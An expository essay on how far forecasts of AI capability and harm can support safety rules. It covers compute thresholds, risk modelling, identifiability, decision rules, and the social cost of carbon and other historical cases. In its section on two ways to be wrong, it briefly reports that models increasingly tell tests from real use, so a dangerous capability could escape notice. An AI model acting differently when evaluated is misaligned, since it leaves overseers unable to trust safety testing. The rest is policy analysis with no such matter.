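# How far forecasts of AI capability and harm can be trusted as a basis for safety rules

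## How forecasts enter AI safety rules

AI safety rules are the laws, official guidelines and company policies that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them apply before any harm has happened, so the people who write them have to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, how much damage will follow, or what the rule itself will change. Some of these forecasts are stated openly as a date or a probability, but others are implicit in a number in a statute, where a reader can easily miss them.

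The European Union's AI Act sets a training-computation threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Under *Article 51*, as published by the EU's AI Act Service Desk, such a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computation. Its provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks, unless the provider can persuade the European Commission that the model does not belong in the class. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

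A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a proxy for danger. It works only if training computation predicts capability, capability predicts danger, and both links last as long as the rule does. The evidence for the first link is decent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calls training computation a useful proxy because scores on standard tests rise with it. It is much less certain that the links will last, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, add that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting the model compute for longer before it answers. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold, while larger budgets bring ordinary models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*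 (2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

The drafters anticipated this. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, describes the figure as "an initial threshold" and states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and of risk. The Commission must amend the number when advances in technology make it outdated, and can classify individual models that fall below it.

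### Four ways in

A fixed threshold like this one reflects a forecast made when the rule was drafted, and it applies to every later model until somebody changes the number. It is attractive because a developer can count FLOP without agreeing with anyone about risk.

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that brings a duty into force, and a compute threshold is the simplest kind. Other triggers depend on a new forecast or a new measurement. The AI Act also includes a forecast trigger, which can apply before the model exists. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of when "it becomes known" that it will. This forecast is unusually good because developers plan training well ahead and allocate the computation up front, according to Recital 112 in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon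 de Reya. Triggers based on measurements are more common in company policies, where a test result showing a particular dangerous capability brings in stricter safeguards.

Rules can also set a ceiling on estimated risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the risk-management organisation SaferAI present aviation as a model for AI. US regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An AI ceiling might limit the cyber damage expected from a model in a year, or the chance of catastrophe in each month of AI development. Murray and colleagues observe that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set no such ceiling. Those frameworks set thresholds for capability, which is only the source of a risk.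 A ceiling needs a harm estimate that regulator and developer both accept, which is much harder to produce than a count of FLOP.

The fourth way is through a timetable for preparation, where the forecast may have little to do with AI. The AI Act gave companies and authorities time to prepare for its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. An amending law postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards were not available in time and member states were slow to set up their authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The original dates rested on a forecast of how fast institutions would work. The new ones do too, because the amendment sets fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards.

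### Forecasts, scenarios and simulation models

A forecast, in the sense that matters for a rule, is a claim about the future definite enough to turn out wrong. A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement of what AI systems will be able to do, for instance that there is a 70 percent chance of a model completing a month-long software project alone by 2028. A harm forecast gives a probability or a size to the damage that AI systems will cause or help to cause. Either can be conditional, holding only if some event or policy occurs, and rule-makers have most use for the conditional kind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make the point well: a 20 percent chance of some event tells an official little about whether a given action would change that chance. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND,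 is itself an odd product of the period. Language models drafted most of it and the human authors checked it.)

A scenario describes a possible course of events that is worth preparing for, and it need not include a probability. Defence planners use scenarios this way, so they can argue for years about how likely a war is and still prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat AI forecasts the same way.

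A simulation model is a set of equations or rules that a computer runs forward to see what follows from chosen inputs. The inputs include parameters, which are numbers that somebody must measure, estimate or assume beforehand. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* lays out scenarios for how future models will spread over different amounts of training computation, counts the models above each compute threshold, and offers the resulting range as a forecast. A simulation's result is a forecast only if someone will vouch for the inputs; otherwise it is a scenario, however precise its numbers are.

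People who seem to disagree about AI are often forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The gap between invention and effect was two to four decades for electric power in American factories, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues would base safety rules on when a capability first exists, because they consider a model that can help design a pathogen a concern from that point. They add that real-world obstacles determine how much the danger grows.

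### From capability to damage

Those obstacles lie along a chain. An AI system must have a capability, the capability must give somebody real help, that person must make an attempt, and the attempt must succeed and do damage. A compact version, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports from earlier work, multiplies three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

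A harm forecast can be calculated by multiplying the probability that an AI capability will exist by two probabilities that depend on what people do with the system. With invented values of 50, 20 and 10 percent, the harm forecast is 1 percent. If a laboratory then demonstrates the capability, the first probability rises to 100 percent, but the harm forecast rises only to 2 percent. A better forecast of AI progress would not improve the estimates of what people will do.

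Forecasts of AI capability often start from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. In December 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found a 50 percent horizon of roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The model therefore fails about half the tasks of that length, so the figure does not show that it can work dependably for five hours.

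Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's success at a task. If 20 percent of novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 30 percent complete it with both a search engine and an AI model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

High capability does not guarantee uplift. In a randomised trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since, but the trial is a good reason not to infer uplift from a test score or a user's impression.

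For the rest of the chain, Murray and colleagues use four factors: the number of people or groups who carry out a type of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They estimate these first for a world with little or no AI and then for one with it. In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups launch ten attacks each per year, one attack in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year. If an AI system doubles the number of attacks each group can launch, doubles the success rate, and lets the groups go after victims with twice as much to lose, three factors double and expected damage rises eightfold, to $80 million a year. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), calls these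 three effects volume uplift, efficacy uplift and target uplift.

Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four factors could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product could, in the worst case, be off by a factor of sixteen in either direction. If a factor of two is the typical error and the four errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the product is typically off by about a factor of four. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when the same few experts supply all the estimates, because those experts may share a mistaken picture of what AI can do.

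Experts supply most of the estimates. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a most likely value and a range, turn the answers into probability distributions, and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and multiplies them to give a spread of possible damage. To connect the spread to a particular AI model, researchers have shown security experts the hardest test problems that the model can solve and asked how likely attackers using such a model would be to manage a given step of an attack. The resulting number is a judgement, and Murray and colleagues concede that there is so far little data on real harm from AI to check it against. They still defend using figures, and fairly, because a numerical prediction is easier to test than a prediction of "significant" damage. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics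 do not move, something is clearly wrong with the model.

### Scoring a forecaster

One way to judge forecasts is by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80 percent probability and six occur. With good calibration, about eight would have occurred, so the forecaster looks overconfident.

The Brier score quantifies this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Each of the six events that occurred contributes (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each of the four that did not contributes (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. The total is 2.8 and the average 0.28. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because answering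 60 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.24 without giving any hint of which six events were coming. A forecaster who knew that would have scored 0.

Ten questions are also too few to show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Even if a forecaster's 80 percent predictions come true 80 percent of the time in the long run, six or fewer out of ten will come true about 12 percent of the time by chance. A long record of settled questions can distinguish bad luck from error, and such records are beginning to exist for short-term questions about AI. No such record exists for the arrival of human-level AI or for a catastrophe that would happen only once. Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record of predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to such questions.

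### Two ways to be wrong

If a forecast is wrong, a rule based on it can address a danger that never arises or overlook a real one. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these risks the "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Needless rules and missing rules do different kinds of harm. A needless rule takes money and effort from its first day, and large companies can bear the compliance work more easily than small ones. It also hinders the open sharing of models and discourages research, though nobody can count the projects that never begin. A missing rule does no harm until the danger arrives, but the harm may then be very large and irreversible. This is the usual argument for acting early. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge its merit but also recognize that, without limits, it would justify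 almost any precaution against a sufficiently terrible possibility.

A failure to act may also take years to become apparent, because the capability must first lead to damage and investigators must then trace that damage to an AI system. Until then, a regulator who has overlooked a real danger has the same damage-free record as one who has sensibly left a harmless technology alone. Testing before release should give earlier warning, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. An unnecessary rule is also hard to identify, because when no disaster follows, the rule may have prevented one or may never have been needed.

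Officials and companies act despite uncertain forecasts, and sometimes they should. In 2025 several AI companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies did not need to forecast an attack, because the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm an attack could cause.

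Suppose a safety rule causes a loss of one unit whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of twenty units if it is. The rule is then worth having if the probability of the danger is above 5 percent. If experts' estimates range from 10 to 40 percent, they disagree widely, but the rule is worth having on any of their estimates. If the estimates range from 1 to 10 percent, the decision depends on who is right. The sizes of the two losses are also estimates, often no more reliable than the probability. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a rule therefore needs to ask whether the forecast is accurate and whether the rule is sound even if it is not.

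## What a model can support when data do not fix its parameters

A model can match every observation so far and still forecast badly, because other values of its parameters would have matched the same observations. A parameter is identified if the available data can determine its value. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict form of this idea, in which a model is identifiable if someone with infinitely many observations could in principle work out its parameters, and unidentifiable if two different settings would produce the same observations.

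### Two curves that start alike

Suppose some measure of AI capability starts at 1. If it grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a year, it equals e^(0.5t) after t years and has no limit. If it instead grows logistically with a ceiling of 100, it equals 100 / (1 + 99e^(−0.5t)), which rises in nearly the same way at first but slows as it approaches the ceiling.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
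|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 20 | 17 |
| 8 | 55 | 36 |
| 10 | 148 | 60 |

If each reading can be off by 10 percent, a reading of 7.1 in year 4 fits both curves. By year 10, the exponential is about two and a half times as high as the other curve.

The problem is harder in practice because the growth rate is also unknown. An exponential with a rate of 0.487 stays within about 1 percent of the logistic curve for the first four years but reaches 130 in year 10. An analyst would need several hundred independent readings from those four years to tell the two apart. Even that many would not help if they shared an error, for instance because they all came from the same flawed test. A single reading from year 10 would be enough, but by then the growth that the rule was meant to address would already have happened.

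A logistic curve has three parameters, so three exact readings would fix it. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, call this structural identifiability. Practical identifiability is how well one can estimate a parameter from the limited, noisy data available. A logistic ceiling can be structurally identifiable and still be very hard to estimate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data cover only the early and middle stages of growth.

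Karami and colleagues measure how loosely data constrain a parameter with an index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the top and bottom of the parameter's confidence interval. If the interval for a ceiling runs from 50 to 5,000, the index is 2. In their simulations, the index generally fell as the data covered a longer period, and adding new kinds of measurement substantially improved the estimates of some parameters.

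The ceiling of some growth curves cannot be estimated even from perfect early data. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it is halfway to its ceiling, then slows. Two such curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are identical until they reach 50. Technology adoption can plausibly behave like this, because early enthusiasts may have little in common with later adopters. If so, data on the enthusiasts contain no information about where adoption will stop.

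The same dispute has arisen over AI. METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 of those models and found that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimise different kinds of error. When they instead modelled capability as the product of a basic component and a reasoning component, they estimated that growth in reasoning would be fastest a year later, in June 2026. They conclude, rightly, that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they do not claim to have shown that progress will level off.

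The estimated date of the turn is also doubtful. Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted before the turn tend to put it close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak while production has kept rising. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's plot still showed an exponential rise when it ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. This is evidence against a turn in mid-2025, but a later one remains possible.

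### Parameters, equations and guesses

A forecaster may be unsure about a parameter, such as whether the growth rate is 0.5 or 0.487, or about the form of the model, such as whether growth is exponential or logistic. The error range printed beside a forecast usually leaves out uncertainty about the form.

Suppose the logistic curve in the table is correct but an analyst assumes exponential growth. One reading a year for four years, each with a typical error of 10 percent, would give the analyst a 95 percent range of roughly 91 to 186 for year 10, when the true value is 60. With 25 readings a year, the range narrows to about 121 to 140, so the extra data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Karami and colleagues likewise warn that their index measures how narrow an interval is, not whether it contains the true value.

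Analysts can sometimes test a model's form directly. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve also better predicted results on tasks they had held back from the fitting. No such test is possible for tasks longer than any in the set, which are often the ones that interest rule-makers most.

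When the data do not fix a parameter, modellers commonly use an expert's best guess or a prior (a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values, chosen before looking at the data). Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain why this selects a value that the data still do not identify. They are writing about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the argument is general. Let p(o) be the distribution of what we observe and z something hidden. Any assumed relationship q(z|o) gives a complete model, p(o)q(z|o), and every such model implies the same distribution of observations, so observations cannot show which relationship is correct.

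Suppose a public register records 100 AI-assisted cyberattacks a year. The true number could be 200 a year if investigators caught half of them, or 1,000 if they caught a tenth. We could not tell which from ten more years of the same register. A model with a prior centred on a detection rate of one half would estimate about 200 attacks a year, but only because of that prior.

An experiment by Sandberg and colleagues illustrates this, probably unintentionally. They simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy readings taken before the curve turned, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, which they present as evidence that knowing the growth rate helps. But their prior treated every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, so its average was already 1, the true ceiling. Ignoring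 the readings and reporting that average would have been more accurate than either estimate.

Expert judgement can still be useful, because an expert may have evidence that the dataset lacks, such as how often cyberattacks go unreported. Sandberg and colleagues consider knowledge of the underlying process the main remedy for bad forecasts. Mukundan and colleagues ask only that anyone who relies on such knowledge justify it.

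### Sensitivity analysis, rival models and bounds

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from each input. The analyst gives each input a range or a probability distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A common measure for an input X and a result Y is Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y). To calculate it, the analyst holds X at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The analyst then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y.

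Suppose a harm forecast is the product of two independent quantities, one uncertain by a factor of ten and the other by a factor of two. If their distributions have the same shape, the more uncertain quantity accounts for 92 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the forecast. A funder who can pay for only one new study should choose one that measures that quantity.

The analysis is "global" because it varies the inputs together. In a logistic forecast for year 10 with a growth rate of 0.3, raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 raises the forecast only from 17 to 20, so the ceiling looks unimportant. With a growth rate of 0.7, the same change raises the forecast from 92 to 523. An analyst who varied one input at a time around the slower rate would miss this. But no sensitivity analysis can vary something that the equations leave out, as an exponential model leaves out the ceiling.

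The obvious remedy is to run several rival models, called an ensemble. The analyst gives them the same inputs as far as possible and reports the spread of results along with an average. Models from different groups often use different equations, so the spread includes some of the uncertainty about which equations to use.

How much averaging several models helps depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each model has a typical error of 10. If the errors are independent, the average of three models has a typical error of 5.8. If half of the variance in each comes from a mistake that all of them share, the typical error is 8.2, and it stays above 7 however many models are averaged. The spread between the models does not reflect the shared mistake, because that mistake moves every result in the same direction. Twenty AI forecasts that all assume steadily growing investment may agree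 closely, but they would all be wrong if investors lost interest.

The economist Charles Manski takes a stricter approach. He reports the whole range of answers that the data allow and narrows it only with assumptions he is prepared to defend. Suppose a regulator asks 100 AI companies whether they had a serious security incident last year. Eighty reply, and 20 of those say yes. The share for the whole group is 20 percent if none of the silent companies had an incident and 40 percent if all of them did. Without assumptions about the silent companies, the regulator can conclude only that the share is between 20 and 40 percent.

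Most analysts would report 25 percent, the share among companies that replied, which assumes that the silent companies resemble them. A regulator might find it easier to defend the weaker assumption that companies that have had incidents are less likely to reply. In that case, the silent companies have had incidents at least as often as the rest, and the range is 25 to 40 percent. Asking 1,000 companies would reduce sampling error, but if a fifth of them still failed to reply, the missing answers would leave a range as wide as before. Getting the silent companies to answer would narrow it.

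Forecasts are a hard case for Manski's method because every observation of the future is missing. With no assumption linking past and future, the bounds on a probability are 0 and 100 percent, which are valid but exclude nothing. In the growth example, one might assume that capability will not fall and that its growth rate will not exceed 0.5. A reading of about 7 in year 4 then gives bounds of roughly 7 and 148 for year 10. Both curves lie inside these bounds, but a sudden acceleration would not. Bounds also depend on accurate data. If many of the companies that replied had missed their own incidents, the true share could be above 40 percent.

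### The social cost of carbon

US climate policy is the best-documented case of regulators using a number that depends on parameters that data could not fix. That number is the social cost of carbon, the value in money of the damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. It lets an agency compare the benefit of a rule, such as a fuel-economy standard, with its cost. Economists estimate it with integrated assessment models, which calculate how emissions change the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, how that concentration affects temperature, and how much income is lost as a result. They then use a discount rate to convert losses in future decades or centuries into a value today.

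The best-known criticism of these models came from Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, who called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). He pointed out that William Nordhaus, who built one of the first, had estimated about $20 a ton or less, while Nicholas Stern's 2007 review had estimated more than $200. If they had swapped inputs, each would have reached roughly the other's estimate.

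Much of the gap comes from the discount rate. The standard formula is R = δ + ηg, where δ is how much less we value welfare merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ of about zero and set η at 1. Nordhaus chose a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2 to match market data. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, Stern's values give a discount rate of 2 percent and Nordhaus's give 5.5 percent. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at Stern's rate and $5 at Nordhaus's. No measurement of the climate could settle this, because the disagreement is partly about what we owe to people not yet born. Pindyck therefore calls δ a policy parameter.

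In the physical science, too, a modest error in one parameter can become a very large error in predicted temperature. In a simple model that Pindyck discusses, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is λ₀ / (1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is the strength of the feedbacks. Raising f from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the warming by a third, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

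Pindyck's harshest criticism is of the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost income. He argues that modellers made it up. They typically chose parameters so that 2°C of warming costs 1 or 2 percent of income and 3 or 4°C costs 2 to 4 percent, then applied the same equation to 5 or 7°C, for which there are no data. Nordhaus supported his figures by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose own figures came from a survey of several such models, so a mistake the models shared could look like independent confirmation.

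The choice of equation can change a model's results greatly or hardly at all. Pindyck quotes two damage functions, 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²) from Nordhaus's model and exp(−βT²) from Martin Weitzman, each giving the fraction of income that remains after warming of T degrees. If we set π₁ to zero and make both functions give a 3 percent loss at 3°C, they give similar losses at 7°C, 14 and 15 percent, because both depend on the square of temperature. If we replace T² with T⁴ in Weitzman's function and refit it to the same 3 percent loss at 3°C, the loss at 7°C is 59 percent. At 2°C the two versions of his function differ by less than one percentage point, so even good data on mild warming would hardly distinguish them.

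Some economists defended the models. John Weyant argued that their wide range of results mostly reflects gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, which would remain without the models. *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) reports his view and adds that government agencies must put some number into their calculations, and that leaving carbon out amounts to choosing zero, the one value everybody knows is wrong. Metcalf and Stock wanted the social cost of carbon to be revised regularly, with published methods and outside review. They thought new research using weather records was already improving the damage functions, at least for mild warming.

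The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Metcalf and Stock concede that the dispute over discount rates is unlikely to end soon and that the models cannot yet handle catastrophes. Pindyck did not want governments to wait. He saw climate policy as insurance against a catastrophe and thought there was a case for starting with a carbon tax at the official figure and adjusting it later. They differ over what should replace a poorly identified model. Pindyck preferred rough, openly subjective estimates of the chance and size of a catastrophe, and he later proposed a panel of experts. A panel would not identify the missing parameters either, but people would be less likely to mistake its answer for a measurement. Metcalf and Stock reply that the government's use of published models is easier to check and to defend in court, which is an advantage even when the resulting number is poor.

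The official values reported by Metcalf and Stock and by Pindyck show how much depended on the assumptions. They are in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, not adjusted for later inflation.

| Date | Body | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | None | Damage too uncertain to value |
| May 2008 | Same | $7 | Average of $14 and zero |
| October 2008 | Same | $2 or $33 | Damage to the US only, or to the world |
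| 2008 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $1 or $4 | Damage to the US only, discounted at 3 or 2 percent |
| 2008 | Same | $40 or $68 | Damage to the world, discounted at 3 or 2 percent |
| 2010 | Interagency Working Group | $21 | Three models, discounted at 3 percent |
| 2013 | Same | $33 | Same method, updated models |

The change from no value to $7 followed a lawsuit. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the highway agency had acted arbitrarily by leaving carbon out, because its value was "certainly not zero." The widest gap in the table comes from a decision about whose losses to count. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the EPA's figure was $1 when it counted only damage to Americans and $40 when it counted damage to everyone.

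The Interagency Working Group, which the government set up to give all agencies the same figures, used two of the tools described above. For each of three discount rates, it ran three models under five economic scenarios, each time with 10,000 random draws of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, for a total of 150,000 runs per rate. It gave every model and scenario equal weight. In the 2013 update, lowering the rate from 5 to 3 percent nearly quadrupled the estimate for 2020, and lowering it to 2.5 percent more than quintupled it. The group published results for all three rates, so readers could see the effect of a choice that data could not settle. But none of the runs explicitly modeled a climate catastrophe, so they could not have shown whether leaving it out was a serious mistake, as Pindyck believed it was.

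Pindyck has since questioned whether drawing parameter values at random is worthwhile. Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes him saying that we know neither the right probability distributions for the parameters nor the right equations to put them in. He would prefer to vary a few key parameters and show how the results change, a cruder method whose output is less likely to be mistaken for knowledge.

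The figure rose further, and had ranged from $42 to $190 a ton before the Trump administration told agencies to stop counting climate damage in their analyses unless the law required it, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. In February 2026 the EPA also rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health or welfare, which the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program describes as the basis of US greenhouse-gas regulation. EPA (2026) said the repeal would save taxpayers more than $1.3 trillion, which is also a forecast. An agency that now leaves climate damage out of its calculations is doing what the highway agency did in 2006.

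### When the gap does not matter

A rule can be sound even if nobody knows the value of a parameter in its model. Mukundan and colleagues, drawing on Manski, suggest asking whether an action would be justified at every value consistent with the evidence.

Suppose a strict rule causes a loss of 10 and prevents a particular harm completely, while a lax rule causes no loss if the harm never comes and a loss of 100 if it does. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss under the lax rule is 100p, so the strict rule is better whenever p is above 10 percent. Knowing that p is between 15 and 60 percent is therefore enough to choose the strict rule, but knowing only that it is between 2 and 30 percent is not enough to choose either.

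Engineers already reason this way. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) ask when a builder should let an image-recognition model inspect X-rays of welds. (ALARP is a British safety principle, "as low as reasonably practicable.") One option is a hybrid in which a human inspector checks the welds that the model flags for the more dangerous defects. They calculate the share of sound welds at which the best option changes, without forecasting what that share will be. The hybrid is best when more than 82.4 percent of welds are sound if porosity is the only defect, and when more than 87.2 percent are sound if cracking is the only defect. A builder who expects between 90 and 95 percent of welds to be sound can choose the hybrid in either case.

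The break-even point depends on the other parameters. If the harm would cost 50 instead of 100, the strict rule is worth having only when p is above 20 percent, so a range of 15 to 60 percent no longer shows whether to adopt it. The same is true if the harm would cost 100 but the strict rule only halves its probability. How much a rule reduces the probability of harm is easily forgotten, and it can be the hardest parameter to measure. For instance, some people want to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up, but nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger.

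When the range of probabilities extends above and below the break-even point, officials still have to choose. They can use one of three decision rules, but there is a serious objection to each.

Choosing by expected value means picking the option with the lowest average loss, which requires a single probability. For a range of 2 to 30 percent, the midpoint is 16 percent, so the lax rule has an expected loss of 16 and the strict rule is the better choice. But when a range covers a factor of fifteen, many analysts would use the geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.02 × 0.30, or 7.7 percent. The lax rule then has an expected loss of 7.7 and is the better choice. Both averages are defensible, and the data favour neither, so the decision depends on a convention that most readers of the analysis would never notice.

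Worst-case choice does not require a single probability. Officials look at the worst result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The pure form of this method ignores probabilities. If the strict rule can lead to a loss of at most 10 and the lax rule to a loss of 100, officials choose the strict rule, even if the chance of harm is one in a million. The objection that Sarma and colleagues raise to unlimited precaution applies fully to this form. A milder form compares expected losses at the worst probability in the range. If that probability is 30 percent, the lax rule has an expected loss of 30 and officials still choose the strict rule, but the choice now depends on the top of the range, which is often the least reliable number in the analysis.

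Minimax regret is a compromise in which officials choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from the best one. If p is 2 percent, the strict rule leads to a loss of 10 and the lax rule to a loss of 2, so choosing the strict rule gives a regret of 8. If p is 30 percent, the loss is still 10 under the strict rule but 30 under the lax rule, so choosing the lax rule gives a regret of 20. Officials therefore choose the strict rule.

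| Range for p | Expected value at the midpoint | Worst probability in the range | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 60 percent | Strict (10 against 37.5) | Strict (10 against 60) | Strict (0 against 50) |
| 2 to 30 percent | Strict (10 against 16) | Strict (10 against 30) | Strict (8 against 20) |
| 2 to 15 percent | Lax (8.5 against 10) | Strict (10 against 15) | Lax (5 against 8) |

With only two options and costs like these, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value at the midpoint of the range. It therefore depends just as heavily on the ends of that range, although it seems to avoid choosing a probability.

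The peculiar weakness of ranking rules by maximum regret is that adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two. Take the range of 2 to 15 percent, where the lax rule ranks above the strict one. Suppose an official proposes a targeted rule that costs 4 and prevents the harm just as well as the strict rule. The targeted rule ranks first. But at 15 percent the lax rule costs 11 more than the targeted rule, so its maximum regret rises to 11. The strict rule's maximum regret is still 8, so it now ranks above the lax one. If the legislature then rejects the targeted rule, the order reverses again, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

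None of these objections is decisive, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. Officials should at least say which decision rule they are using before they see what it recommends. Otherwise they can pick the rule that gives the answer they want. Pindyck made a similar criticism of climate modellers, who he said could choose inputs to get the results they wanted.

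## Past policies built on contested models

Governments have acted on the social cost of carbon even though it is poorly identified. They have also relied on disputed models to fight a livestock epidemic and a pandemic, manage a fishery and protect the ozone layer. Enough time has passed to see what followed in each case, and the harm from the errors ranged from slight to disastrous.

### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

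Foot-and-mouth disease is a viral infection that spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. When it reached Britain in February 2001, the authorities banned the movement of livestock and killed the animals on infected farms and on farms that had had contact with them. Cases kept rising through March, so from 27 March the government began a "contiguous cull", which extended the killing to every farm next to an infected one, whether or not its animals looked ill. The target was to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours. Officials rarely met it, according to *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009).

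Three groups supplied models: one at Imperial College London, one at the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh, and one at the government's Veterinary Laboratories Agency. British officials had become used to advice from modellers in the 1990s, during the BSE (mad cow disease) epidemic. *The model crisis, or how to have critical promiscuity* describes how Roy Anderson's group at Oxford, which included the young physicist Neil Ferguson, modelled the spread of BSE among cattle. By 2001 both men were at Imperial.

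The Cambridge and Edinburgh model treats every farm separately. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, give the central equation of a later version. In simplified form it is:

rate at which farm A infects farm B = infectiousness of A × susceptibility of B × K(distance)

The first two terms rise with the number of cattle and sheep on each farm, and K falls as the farms get further apart. A computer uses these rates to decide by chance which farms catch the disease, then repeats the simulated epidemic many times. In such a model, a contiguous cull helps by removing animals that are infected but not yet ill and by leaving fewer farms nearby for the virus to reach.

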